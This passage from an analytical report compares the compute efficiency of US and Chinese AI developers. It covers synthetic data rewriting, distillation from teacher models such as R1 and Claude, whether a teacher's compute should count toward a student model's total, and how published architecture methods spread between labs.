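| One rewritten version, repeated 10 times | 27.4% |
| 10 rewritten versions, used once each | 28.9% |

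The model processed roughly the same amount of text each time, so the five-point improvement came from the wording. Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice for K2's actual training, so the gain there was probably smaller.

Another language model did the rewriting, and the 6ND estimate of training compute doesn't count that model's operations. The same problem arises with Microsoft's Phi-4. Developers in both countries use synthetic data, and an analyst who ignores the compute used to generate it will overstate the efficiency of the developers who use the most.

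### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can save compute because a teacher model's answers show the student model how to solve a problem. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good answer by trial and error, and often gets only one reward for an answer thousands of tokens long.

DeepSeek showed this in early 2025 by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers R1 generated. The table gives estimates of pre-training compute and the scores that Epoch AI lists. The estimates for the Qwen models assume that Alibaba trained them on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter version.

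| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (expert science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
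| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model came within five points of R1 on MATH with about a quarter of the compute, but it was 22 points behind on GPQA. The 1.5B model scored only nine points above random guessing on GPQA, a four-choice test. The 32B model used about as much pre-training compute as R1 and scored lower on all three tests.

Epoch also compared the distilled models with ones that hadn't learned from R1. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, so a developer that distils for popular benchmarks may look more efficient than it would on a broader set of tests.

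There is little evidence on broader capability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's smaller models also provide indirect evidence. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall.

Epoch tentatively concludes from cases like these that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Developers also still need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings.

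In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be a large amount for post-training, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model. Training a model the size of MiniMax-M2 on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of M2's estimated pre-training compute (inferred).

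The accusation doesn't show how much capability the companies gained. Anthropic competes with all three, and even an accurate token count wouldn't show how useful the tokens were. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot distils from its own models. It trained nine specialist teacher models for K3 in-house, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That accounts for one part of K3's training but doesn't rule out the use of outside models in other parts.

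Distillation from a rival's model helps developers that are behind, since the developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from. Chinese developers have mostly been behind the US frontier, so they have had more to gain from distillation, but a US company that was behind could use it too.

### Whether to count the teacher's compute

The case for counting the teacher's compute is that the student couldn't have reached its capability with so little compute of its own without the teacher. If an analyst leaves out the teacher's compute, the student's developer gets credit for savings that depended on another company's training run. The student's own total also doesn't show how much compute a developer would need to reach the same level without a stronger model to learn from.

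The case against counting a teacher model's compute in the student's total is that the teacher's developer had already used it and would have done so anyway. Many students can learn from the same teacher, and there is no obvious way to divide its training compute among them. The teacher may also have been trained on other models' outputs. Published research raises a similar problem, because it passes on the results of compute-intensive experiments and nobody adds that compute to a model's total.

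A middle option is to count only the compute the teacher used to write the training data. Suppose MiniMax-M2 had learned from 100 billion tokens written by a Claude model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4.x. Generating those tokens would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% to 10% of M2's estimated pre-training compute. Adding Nesov's figure for the teacher's entire training, 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would multiply M2's total by 35 to 84.

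Whether to count a teacher model's compute also affects estimates for US models. Meta said it used the much larger Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick. Counting Behemoth in full would raise Maverick's total compute about 25-fold and turn its near tie with V3 into a large Chinese advantage.

An analyst estimating how much compute a follower needs to catch up should count only the part of the teacher's compute that went into writing the data. An estimate of the compute needed to build the capability from scratch should also include the teacher's training. If a company builds teachers specially for one model, like the specialists for V4 and K3, the compute for training them belongs in that model's total either way.

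### Who benefits from published methods

Developers soon adopt each other's useful methods. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and a version of its shared experts. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's narrower experts are essentially the same as those in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a US model from NVIDIA. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the remaining standard attention with DeepSeek's sparse version. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's way of connecting layers.

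Epoch argues that this exchange helps developers with a lot of compute as much as those with little. US companies can read Chinese technical reports and use whatever works. They publish much less, so Chinese developers have to learn about US methods from researchers who change jobs or work them out from public clues. If we count only published methods, the exchange may even favour US companies.

A rival can copy a closed method fairly quickly once it knows the idea works. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But a new training run might take three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Even with copying, MiniMax and Zhipu still use most of their research compute for experiments.

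The opposing view is that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more inventive. A company with little compute has more reason to try a risky design that could save a lot of it, while a failed experiment costs a leading US developer more because of its scale. The best example is DeepSeek's V2, which was much more compute-efficient than Meta's and Alibaba's models.

Epoch still leans towards the richer companies, partly because they can pay researchers more. It estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It also points out that OpenAI and Google developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because those companies had a head start as well as more compute.

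Scarcity probably has more influence on the kind of efficiency that developers pursue. Chinese companies have had to work with slower links between chips, and many of their best-known designs, such as compressed attention and K3's narrower experts, save memory or communication. These designs make a limited cluster more useful, but the saving mostly doesn't appear in capability per FLOP. Scarcity can even reduce compute efficiency. With faster links between its chips, Moonshot might have given K2 a larger pool of experts and reached the same loss with fewer FLOP.
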